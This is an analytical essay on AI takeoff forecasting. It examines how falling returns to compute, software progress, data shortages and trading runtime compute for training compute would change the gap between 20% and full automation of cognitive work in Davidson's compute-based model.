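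If a model's size is a proxy for compute, and its newness for better algorithms and data, then extra compute helps least on long tasks. If long tasks are also the last to be automated, returns to physical compute would fall as AI nears full automation. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need more training, including reinforcement learning, to combine short steps into long pieces of work.

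But model size is a poor proxy for compute. A small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little. The study also counts all of a model's parameters, including inactive ones, so OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B counts as large although it uses only about 5 billion parameters for each word. Newer models were also often trained with more compute, and many reason before answering. A clean test would be to train models that differ only in compute and give them the same tasks.

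### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring whether AI can do whole jobs. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Together, the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000. People compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the AI's work passes if a client would find it at least as good.

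When Mazeika (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, introduced the test in October 2025, the best AI agent passed 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was passing 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave the figure as 16.1% at the time.)

Success does not fall with project length here; if anything, models do slightly better on projects that took people longer. AI can do digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but it still cannot transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. These failures look more like missing abilities than random errors, which favours the explanation that implies a wide gap.

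The best score, however, rose by 2.0 in log-odds in nine months, more than six times the survey's pace. At that rate, going from 20% to 95% would take less than two years. Extrapolating from two points is risky, and the agents' setup also changed. The newer agents had a second AI criticising their work, and Fable 5 could spend $150 per project, three times the usual limit. But even a third of this pace would be twice the survey's. The survey gave each model one attempt at a short answer, so its ten-year estimate for that rise is probably too long for agents that can use software and revise their work.

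### Has AI reached the start point?

No test measures whether AI can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and the closest ones disagree widely.

OpenAI's GDPval compares AI with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. In updated results, the best model equalled or beat the professional about 74% of the time. OpenAI has not published a GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, up from 18.1% for its predecessor. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers 55 professional specialisms, the model scored 59.3%. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says this is not good enough to take over a whole stream of legal work, but is improving quickly.

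Such scores overstate how much of a job AI can do. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could do a digital job from start to finish. A person would still have to work out what needs doing and assemble the files.

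The MIT survey's results greatly overcount the tasks AI can automate, even though they seem to put AI far beyond 20%. About 63% of the catalogued tasks passed the survey's filter, and the best models of 2025 succeeded on around 70% of those, or 44% of all tasks. But a task could pass the filter even if AI would save only a tenth of the time. And at a 70% success rate, somebody has to check every answer, which may take more time than the AI saves.

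The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, can understate AI's abilities. If AI does nine-tenths of a project well and botches the rest, the project fails, but Davidson would count the nine-tenths if a firm could easily use that part. The best score was about 4 percentage points short of 20% in July, and on its recent trend would have passed 20% by September. But the index covers only remote work, while Davidson also counts the mental part of physical jobs. If remote work makes up half of cognitive work by pay, and AI can do little of the other half, AI would have to do 40% of remote work to reach the start point.

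AI is probably close to the start point but has not clearly reached it. The models failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees in November, which also suggests that AI still has some way to go.

Economic data suggest that AI is much further from 20% automation. In 2023 Davidson cited estimates of $10–100 billion for the AI market, so even the top figure would have to grow a hundredfold to reach the $10 trillion a year he equated with 20% automation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that revenue at the leading AI companies has grown at historically fast rates, but $10 trillion would be a tenth of world output. The report also says that about 53% of people adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, and estimates the benefit to American users, beyond what they paid, at $172 billion a year. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output,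 so a proportional share of $10 trillion would be nearly 15 times that benefit.

These figures describe how people use AI now, while the start point depends on what AI could do if firms made adopting it a priority for a year. Most firms have other priorities, and some face regulation or have data that AI can't easily use. Competition also keeps prices below the value of the work. If AI does a $100 task for $1, its developer's revenue rises by only $1. Low revenue is therefore weak evidence that AI hasn't reached the start point, although revenue in the trillions would be strong evidence that AI had passed it.

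### What passing the start point would do to the gap

Davidson uses the distance from the largest training run to full automation as an upper bound on the gap. This holds only while AI is short of 20% automation, where the gap starts. Once a training run passes that point, the distance becomes a lower bound.

Adding roughly 1 OOM a year to GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP puts the largest training runs of 2026 at around 10²⁹, give or take an OOM. Assuming full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap between 20% and full automation is less than 7 OOMs if AI can't yet automate 20% of tasks, and at least 7 if it can. Davidson's best guess puts the 20% point at 10³², 3 OOMs above the 2026 runs, so if AI has already reached that point, at least one of his figures needs revising.

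| Assumption | Start point | Full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's best guess | 10³² | 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs |
| Start point at 10²⁹, same requirement for full automation | 10²⁹ | 10³⁶ | 7 OOMs |
| Start point at 10²⁹, same gap | 10²⁹ | 10³³ | 4 OOMs |
| Start point at 10²⁹, both requirements fall | 10²⁹ | 10^31.2 | 2.2 OOMs |

The last row follows the pattern in Davidson's estimates, where lowering the requirement for full automation by 8 OOMs lowers the start point by about 5. An early start point would then suggest that AI is easier to build than he thought, and the gap would be narrower.

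That inference is reasonable if AI reaches 20% by getting better at most kinds of work. It is much weaker if most of the 20% comes from programming and a few other fields where computers can check the answers. In that case, the hard tasks would be as far off as before, and the gap would be closer to 7 OOMs than to 2. Davidson rejected a 5% start point because of this kind of isolated success.

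## Why software progress offsets part of the widening

If returns to compute halve once AI reaches the start point, a gap of 4 OOMs becomes a gap of 8. Takeoff would last twice as long if effective compute kept growing at the same rate. But effective compute includes software, and researchers measure software progress by the compute it replaces. On a flatter curve, the same improvement in training methods replaces more compute, so the gap and the measured speed of software progress both grow.

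### Turning a better method into compute

The usual conversion is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues calculate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They score a model trained with compute C, then apply the new method to a model with the same training compute and record the higher score. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to reach that higher score. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method needs five times as much compute, the gain is 5, or 0.7 OOMs.

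The third step depends on the slope of the old method's curve. In the invented exam, where each OOM adds ten points, a method that adds five points is worth half an OOM, or about 3 times as much effective compute. If each OOM added only five points, the same method, still adding five points, would be worth a whole OOM, or 10 times as much.

Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to techniques that improve a model after its main training run. Most improved the model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute.

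InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on examples of people following instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tasks, and no gain on many more. The largest gain is probably due in large part to how flat the old curve was. Predicting more internet text does little to teach a model to follow instructions, so matching InstructGPT that way would take an enormous amount of compute.

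### How long the crossing takes

Let D be the distance between partial and full automation in units of capability, and b the number of units that each OOM of compute adds. Physical compute grows by h OOMs a year, and better software adds s units of capability a year. Then

gap = D/b

growth of effective compute = h + s/b

crossing time = (D/b) ÷ (h + s/b) = D/(b·h + s)

A lower slope widens the gap, but it also makes each year of software progress count for more OOMs of effective compute. Dividing the gap by yearly progress cancels these two effects, so the slope affects only the contribution of physical compute.

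The table uses D = 4 and h = s = 0.5. Its last column shows the alternative, in which software adds a fixed 0.5 OOMs a year to effective compute, however flat the curve is. The crossing time is then D/(b × (h + 0.5)).

| Slope b | Gap | Growth of effective compute | Crossing time | Crossing time if software is a fixed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 OOMs | 1 OOM a year | 4 years | 4 years |
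| 0.5 | 8 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs a year | 5.3 years | 8 years |
| 0.25 | 16 OOMs | 2.5 OOMs a year | 6.4 years | 16 years |
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite | 8 years | Never |

In the bottom row, extra compute is worthless and the gap is infinite, yet AI still crosses it in eight years through software alone.

More generally, if software supplies a share σ of progress before returns fall, halving the returns multiplies the crossing time by 2/(1 + σ). Tadepalli cites a breakdown of Ho and colleagues' capability scale in which software adds 0.30 units a year and compute adds 0.27. That makes software's share 52%, so halving the returns would lengthen the crossing time by about a third.

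### Moving the curve left or moving it up

Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model treats software as a multiplier on compute, so an algorithm that is three times as efficient adds 0.48 OOMs of effective compute at any scaling slope. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the conventional approach. In the model, doubling the gap without changing the software inputs therefore doubles the time needed to cross it, before any speed-up from AI doing research.

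On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, a multiplier moves the curve left because each level of capability now takes less compute. Software that adds a fixed amount of capability moves the curve up. If the curve is a straight line, these shifts are equivalent, since moving it left by one OOM is the same as moving it up by b units. Cunningham and colleagues find that the relation has looked close to a straight line over many OOMs, so the historical record provides little evidence about which kind of shift better describes software progress.

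Moving the curve left and moving it up have different effects once the curve bends. If software moves the curve left, the bend stays at the same level of capability, and better algorithms only bring AI to it sooner. If software moves the curve up, the bend stays at the same amount of compute, and software keeps adding as much capability as before. The effect of software therefore depends on why returns are lower. If the remaining tasks are simply harder, both compute and software will probably add less capability. If developers are running out of good text for larger training runs, a better way of training on programming problems may help as much as before.

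There is evidence that some software progress acts as a constant multiplier on compute and some does not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared a modern transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017. Both improved at nearly the same rate with compute, and the modern one needed less of it by a roughly constant factor, which is consistent with a multiplier. But no single multiplier describes InstructGPT, whose gain ranged from nothing to the equivalent of thousands of times more compute. OpenAI's o1 is also much more capable than GPT-4o with no improvement in pretraining loss, so its training had a different effect from a larger pretraining run.

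Since much of the recent progress has come after pretraining, the crossing time at half the original slope is probably closer to 5.3 years than to 8 in this example. However, s has to measure progress on the work that AI still can't do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and think the narrow ones could accelerate first. A year of very rapid progress in programming might therefore add little to s for tasks near the end of the gap.

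### If returns were lower all along

The discussion so far has assumed that the slope falls during takeoff. A forecaster might instead discover that the slope was always lower than people thought. The gap would then be wider but would not take longer to cross, because software would also have accounted for more of the progress already observed.

In Ho and colleagues' estimates, for example, algorithms improve fourfold a year with Llama 2's slope (about 11 points per OOM on the Epoch Capabilities Index) and 20-fold with Llama 3.1's (about 7 points). Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute, and the table uses 4.5.

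| | Slope of 11 points per OOM | Slope of 7 points per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year from physical compute | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| Points a year from software | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Total points a year | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| OOMs needed to gain 40 points | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Years needed to gain 40 points | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Combining the gap from the flatter curve with the software estimate from the steeper one would give 4.6 years, more than 50% longer, so the slope and the rate of software progress have to come from the same analysis.

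The error can also go the other way. Cunningham and colleagues regress index scores on compute across many models and get a slope of 6.5 points per factor of e, or 15 points per OOM. With that slope, physical compute accounts for nearly 10 of the 14 points a year, and software improves less than twofold a year. Such a regression probably overstates the effect of compute, because larger models also tend to be newer and have better software.

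### Gains that appear only at scale

The crossing-time formula assumes that software would improve just as quickly if developers stopped adding compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to doubt this. Its experiments compared small transformers with LSTMs, the neural networks that were standard for language before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this trend is extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

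The study estimates that efficiency improved about 3,360-fold for large models from 2012 to 2023, but under 100-fold for small ones. Without the two innovations that depend on scale, the gain for large models is only about 2.6-fold.

This kind of gain grows with the size of training runs, even if nobody invents anything. For example, a lab might train ever-larger transformers using one design that is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Their software would appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. The apparent progress is a return to compute, so it belongs in b rather than s.

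Tadepalli converts the 2.6-fold gain into a rate of 0.09 log points, or 0.04 OOMs, a year. With s = 0.04 in the example, crossing the original gap takes 7.4 years. Halving the slope raises that to 13.8 years, so software offsets almost none of the widening.

That is too pessimistic as a description of recent progress. The LSTM result extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which also left out reinforcement learning and improvements in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Gains from scale alone can't explain that improvement. The Claude models that Anthropic has trained with no more than 10²⁶ FLOP are further evidence of this.

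Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show how gains from scale could run out. Let A be the quality of algorithms and T the training compute, both in suitable units:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help here only while A is below T, so if compute stops growing, capability stops rising at T². One reply, given in the same appendix, is that developers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they expected to train large models. If they expected compute to stay fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that make good use of small training runs, as academic researchers already do.

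Innovations whose benefits grow with scale could also undo some of the flattening. If researchers found an architecture that improved on the transformer the way the transformer improved on the LSTM, the slope would rise again and the gap would narrow. But according to Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

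### Experiments need compute too

Most research compute goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's final training runs used only 10% of its research compute in 2024. If compute grew more slowly, researchers could run fewer experiments, and software progress might slow too.

How much software progress would slow depends on whether small experiments remain informative. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in much larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers expect limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

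In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) expect a much larger slowdown. In their model, investment in compute also produces better algorithms. Because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that horizons must grow in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, they find that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

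The next table compares this assumption with the two earlier ones. The crossing takes four years in each case if nothing changes.

| What changes | Software adds a fixed amount of capability | Software is a fixed multiplier | Software is a multiplier that grows in step with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to compute halve | 5.3 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| Growth of physical compute halves | 5.3 years | 5.3 years | 8 years |
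| Both halve | 6.4 years | 10.7 years | 16 years |

The bottom row is a realistic worry, since disappointing returns might persuade investors to pay for fewer chips.

The third column is hard to reconcile with the events of 2026 if compute means the size of the final training run, because capabilities rose quickly while Anthropic's runs stayed small. It is easier to defend if compute means everything a developer has, including the chips used for experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept increasing their compute spending three- to fourfold a year. Lower returns to large training runs might therefore do little harm to software progress, since developers could move chips from training to research as long as they kept buying chips.

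### Estimates of software progress

An Epoch AI study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which Tadepalli uses, found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, or a little under threefold progress a year. Later estimates are mostly higher. Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, and Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold a year. Epoch AI guesses about tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025.

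Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The lowest estimates cover only pretraining, while MIRI also includes everything after it. MIRI also measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability level that someone has already reached. This can be faster than progress at the frontier, because a small model can learn from a larger model's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Better data of this sort counts as software in nearly all these estimates.

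Measured software progress also depends on the performance target. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Because that target is fixed and now very easy to reach, the estimate excludes any gains that appear only in larger models.

Estimates of software progress also have statistical problems. Developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2024, and some estimates come from fitting a line to a handful of models. Epoch AI mentions one such fit that implied 30,000-fold progress a year. More complex methods often assume that every lab has equally good software on a given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times too fast.

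When estimates of software progress agree, the agreement may not mean much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three prominent estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months, but one is for training compute and another is based on the prices of running open models, and the two need not fall at the same rate.

The following table shows how much these differences affect takeoff if physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software keeps adding the same amount of capability after returns halve.

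| Estimate | Software progress per year | In OOMs | Software's share of progress | Increase in crossing time if returns halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | 0.32 | 33% | 50% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 0.54 | 45% | 37% |
| Chan and colleagues | 6.3-fold | 0.80 | 55% | 29% |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.00 | 60% | 25% |
| MIRI, upper figure | 60-fold | 1.78 | 73% | 16% |

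If software is instead a fixed multiplier, the increase is 100% in every row. The effect of flatter scaling on takeoff therefore depends more on how software and compute combine than on whether software improves threefold or thirtyfold a year.

### When the old method could never catch up

If the old method levels off before it can match the new one, C′ does not exist. The gap and the growth of effective compute are then both infinite on the old scale, so their ratio is undefined.

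Changing the reference method can make the effective-compute scale usable again. Suppose a new kind of AI gains as much from each doubling of compute as current methods gain from a 1,000-fold increase. A doubling is 0.3 OOMs and a factor of 1,000 is 3 OOMs, so the new curve is ten times as steep. Each OOM of physical compute counts as ten OOMs of effective compute on the old scale and one on the new scale. A gap of 4 OOMs on the old scale is therefore 0.4 OOMs on the new one. If physical compute grows by half an OOM a year and software does not improve further, crossing the gap takes 0.8 years on either scale. The new scale would still give this answer if the old method had a ceiling.

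Davidson and colleagues note that compute-equivalent gains always depend on the family of models used for comparison. The 2023 model fixes that family by expressing everything in 2020 FLOP, so it can't switch to another family's scale.

Comparisons between models released years apart are unreliable even without a breakthrough. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, would have used training compute about a million times as efficiently as GPT-2. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' algorithms look. Nobody tests such a factor directly, and multiplying the gains from separate innovations can exaggerate the total. In the experiments with small models, multiplying the individual gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9.

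Forecasters could measure progress as capability gained per year instead of converting software progress into FLOP. They would still need a value for D, which no capability index yet provides.

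## Data, training environments and runtime compute as substitutes for training compute

Davidson's 2023 model has no input for data or for training environments, which are the coding tests, games and simulated workplaces in which AI practises by trial and error. Davidson lists this among the model's limitations and notes that takeoff could be slower if good data takes a long time to collect and faster if it doesn't. *GATE* also leaves out the availability and quality of data.

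Davidson's suggested fix is to redefine the gap as a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute, with more or better data and environments, or with both. Parts of the existing model would carry over, since investors can pay for data as well as chips, and AI can help to produce both. But Davidson cautions that the supply of high-quality data, unlike compute, was not already doubling every one to three years. He didn't build this version. Instead, he lengthened his final forecast of takeoff by about 30% to allow for several frictions that the model leaves out, including the work of gathering data.

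### How a shortage of data flattens the curve

According to the lecture notes *Scaling Laws*, a language model's loss falls as a power law in its number of parameters, its training data or its compute, as long as the other two inputs aren't holding it back. A common equation combines the first two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) proves that the usual curve of performance against compute is what such an equation gives when developers always choose the best split, so a model trained with any other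 split would perform worse than the curve predicts.

A developer who runs out of data can't choose the best split. To see the effect, set today's avoidable loss (everything above E) to 1, and suppose half of it comes from the model being too small and half from too little data, with both exponents equal to 0.3. If the model becomes n times as large and the dataset d times as large, the avoidable loss is (n^−0.3 + d^−0.3)/2.

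| Extra compute | Data keeps pace | Data grows half as fast | No new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 OOM | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 2 OOMs | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 4 OOMs | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 8 OOMs | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

When data keeps pace with model size, each OOM of compute increases both by half an OOM. In the next column, each OOM of compute increases data by only a quarter of an OOM and model size by three quarters.

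The data shortage has little effect after one OOM, but the effect grows. If full automation requires a loss of 0.25, it takes 4 OOMs when data keeps pace and about 5 when data grows half as fast. If it requires a loss of 0.06, it takes 8 OOMs when data keeps pace and about 12 when it grows half as fast. In the long run, this slower data growth halves the returns to compute. With no new data, the loss cannot fall below 0.50, however much compute developers add. This is an error floor like the ones discussed earlier, except that more data would remove it.

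The last column also shows a limit to Davidson's fix. Compute can replace data up to a point, but under this equation it can't cross the whole gap alone unless developers find a way to use compute to produce data.

### Is good text running out?

In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter argues that poor data could delay automation by years and leave some sectors practically immune to it. The review cites a 2022 forecast that developers might run out of high-quality text by 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The existing supply could also shrink, since the New York Times had already withdrawn its articles from some training datasets, and authors and image libraries were suing developers over copyright. Kannegieter thinks that large companies could easily absorb fines, but that a court order against using a disputed dataset, or any model trained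 on it, would be a serious setback.

As of the end of 2026, AI has kept improving at least as fast as before. The forecast may still have been right about text, although it assumed no major gains in data efficiency, an assumption its authors called unrealistic. The GPT-4.5 team said that data had replaced compute as their main constraint. Developers then made much of their further progress through reinforcement learning (RL). A shortage of text may therefore have flattened the pretraining curve without slowing AI progress as a whole.

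Kannegieter also worries that AI-generated text will contaminate the web. If each generation of models is trained on the last one's output, errors accumulate, as they do when someone photographs a photograph. In Kannegieter's illustration, each copy keeps 90% of the previous one's quality, so less than half is left after seven copies. Experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, which the review cites, found that models trained this way lose the rarer parts of the original data. This loss would matter most near the end of the gap if the last tasks to be automated involve many unusual situations. Hiring people to write fresh data may not help. One study estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used language models to complete a task.

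Davidson agreed with the general direction of Kannegieter's argument but suggested that synthetic (AI-generated) data might end up better than random internet text. Kannegieter replied that synthetic data would have to stay true to the real world and preserve the right mix of common and rare cases.

Reasoning models have since provided some support for Davidson's reply. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes two that learned from worked solutions before their RL training. Phi-4-reasoning's reasoning stage took less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining. Llama-Nemotron Ultra's RL stage took less than 1% as much, and the model's scores were comparable to o1's. Good data evidently saved a great deal of compute. But many of the worked solutions came from models that could already reason well, so this is better evidence about catching up with the frontier than about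 advancing it.

A developer can advance the frontier by letting its best model think about each problem for a long time, keeping the solutions that pass a check, and training the next model to find them more directly. The expected effects of using runtime compute in training, in GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, range from reviving pretraining to a form of recursive self-improvement. The solutions are also getting cheaper to produce. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used set of benchmarks, is falling about 73-fold a year.

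This differs from photographing a photograph because the check throws out many of the errors instead of copying them. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* points out that a computer can sometimes verify code automatically, so developers can generate unlimited training data for programming. In the example above, this would move a developer from the column with no new data towards the one where data keeps pace. Automatic checking works much less well for a business plan.

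### Better data already counts as software progress

Davidson's omission is smaller than it looks, because most estimates of software progress include improvements in data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose experiments left out improvements in data and RL, implies that efficiency rises about 2.1-fold (0.32 OOMs) a year. Epoch AI's guess for all of training is tenfold (1 OOM) a year. If both figures are right, about two-thirds of software progress, measured in OOMs, comes from data, RL and other methods that the experiments didn't cover.

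That is only a loose upper limit on the share from data. The two estimates cover different years, and the low end of Epoch AI's range is twofold, which would leave nothing for data. Still, anyone who adds data to the model as a separate input has to subtract its contribution from software progress to avoid counting it twice.

Better data may also help with fewer kinds of work than a more efficient architecture does. A million new programming exercises, for example, mainly make AI better at programming.

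### What practice costs

RL requires tasks, environments in which to attempt them and a way to score the results. *Slowdown After 2028*, written when OpenAI's o3 was new, found no public evidence that training on automatically checkable problems generalised far beyond competition mathematics and coding. It raised the possibility that such training mostly brings out abilities a model already has from pretraining, in which case pretraining would limit how far RL could go.

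AI has since improved at much messier work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test based on freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months. This improvement makes the strongest version of the doubt hard to maintain, but it doesn't show how far RL generalises, because developers may have trained their models on similar projects.

The same index gives a rough idea of what realistic practice tasks cost. Its 240 projects cost a little over $140,000, or about $580 each, so 100,000 similar projects would cost $58 million. If a model attempted each one 100 times, and someone earning $60 an hour spent ten minutes judging each attempt, the judging would add $100 million. Doing this for a hundred occupations would cost about $16 billion. That is a lot for one developer but very little compared with the $10 trillion a year that automating a fifth of cognitive work would be worth.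 If a computer could judge the attempts, the total would fall to about $6 billion.

Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for work that someone can judge in ten minutes. Time is a harder problem when nobody can judge the work until its consequences appear. A developer can hire more people to read marketing plans, but can't get the results of a five-year clinical trial in a month. A good simulation would help, but building one requires knowing how patients respond to the treatment, which the trial is meant to find out.

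### Why the gap would be uneven across occupations

As a rough guide, work will be short of data where examples are scarce or answers are hard to check, two of the obstacles listed in the *Takeoff speeds report*. The cases below are illustrative.

| | Quick to check | Slow or hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Many recorded examples** | Programming, mathematics | Marketing, policy analysis |
| **Few recorded examples** | Diagnosing a leak, adjusting factory machines | Running a company, planning a city |

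For programming and mathematics, developers can use compute to make more data. For marketing, they have plenty of examples to imitate but no cheap way to tell whether a new campaign is better than the old ones. A plumber knows quickly whether a repair has worked, but few plumbers record what they saw and tried. For running a company, developers have neither many recorded examples nor a cheap way to judge results. Kannegieter argues that most expertise never gets written down, and that learning by trial is very expensive in safety-critical work, where most early attempts will turn out badly.

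Medicine has many written records, but developers may not be able to use them. Kannegieter thinks professional groups are unlikely to block the use of their data in most fields, but more likely to succeed in health care, which makes up 18% of the American economy. Such restrictions could affect the effective-compute gap, unlike a ban on using AI in hospitals, because they could stop developers from training a capable AI doctor.

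Suppose data keeps pace for 80% of cognitive tasks but grows only half as fast for the other 20%, and both groups must reach the loss of 0.25 used earlier. AI could do the first group after 4 OOMs and the second after about 5. If the second group got no new data, AI would stop at 80% of tasks. A forecaster who measured returns only on programming and mathematics would miss this, because returns on those tasks would stay strong throughout.

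AI research is mostly on the favourable side of this divide. The reviewer of Davidson's report notes that the field involves a lot of coding, has many benchmarks for measuring progress, and needs little physical work. Automating it early could speed up progress on everything else, although better algorithms can only reduce the number of medical records AI needs, not supply missing ones.

### Letting models think for longer

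A developer short of training compute can also use more runtime compute. Instead of training a more capable model, it can give a weaker one more time to think, or have it produce many answers and submit the best. In an experiment that Davidson cites, OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A model 30 times larger takes about 30 times as much compute to run, so generating the 100 solutions takes only about three times as much compute as generating one answer with the larger model.

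Davidson estimated that this trade could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1–3 OOMs, and possibly more. As an illustration, he suggested that a model could make up for a training run ten times too small by thinking for 100 times as long. *GATE* uses the same rate, with about 2 OOMs of runtime compute replacing 1 OOM of training compute, up to a cap. The figures Ord used to compare RL with pretraining imply a slightly better rate of 1.5 OOMs to 1.

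Davidson thought that experiments supported trading runtime compute for training compute over at least a few OOMs, while a theoretical argument seemed to let the trade continue almost indefinitely. The reviewer saw no conflict between the two, because the trade stops at about 3 OOMs in a theoretical model the reviewer had worked through. The version of the Full Takeoff Model under review left the trade out, and the reviewer wanted it included because it affects the results so much. Davidson found that including it brings full automation forward by about five years with his best-guess settings.

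The table applies the trade to a gap that lower returns have widened to 8 OOMs, from 10³² FLOP at the start point to 10⁴⁰ FLOP at full automation. It assumes that 2 OOMs of runtime compute replace 1 OOM of training compute and that the start point doesn't move.

| Training compute replaced | Training run for full automation | Gap | Increase in thinking | Running cost, compared with the fully trained model |
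|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁴⁰ | 8 OOMs | None | Same |
| 1 OOM | 10³⁹ | 7 OOMs | 100-fold | 32 times |
| 2 OOMs | 10³⁸ | 6 OOMs | 10,000-fold | 1,000 times |
| 3 OOMs | 10³⁷ | 5 OOMs | 1,000,000-fold | 32,000 times |

When a model trained with less compute thinks for longer to compensate, its runtime compute rises by less than the amount of thinking, because the model is also smaller. Under the Chinchilla rule, cutting training compute tenfold makes the model about 3.2 times smaller and reduces the compute needed for each step of thinking by the same factor.

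Even so, costs rise quickly. If the fully trained model could do an hour's work for $1, replacing 1 OOM of training would raise the price to $32, and replacing 2 OOMs would raise it to $1,000. A firm that pays its staff $50 an hour would accept the $32 price but not the $1,000 one. Davidson's definition of "readily perform" requires AI to be profitable, so at these prices the trade narrows the gap by about 1 OOM for ordinary work. It could narrow the gap further for research worth $1,000 an hour to a lab.

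Falling prices would allow more runtime compute to be substituted for training compute. If running costs fell 73-fold a year, as MIRI finds for the benchmark index, they would offset a 1,000-fold cost increase in about 19 months. That rate may not apply to work at the limit of what AI can do.

A developer also has to consider its total spending on compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that evidence on the tradeoff between training and runtime compute implies spending roughly as much on running models as on training them. If a 1% increase in training compute replaces 2% of runtime compute, the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance is to spend twice as much on training as on running. Substituting as much runtime compute for training compute as the tradeoff allows would make sense only if the model had very few tasks to do or the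 developer couldn't get enough compute for a larger training run.

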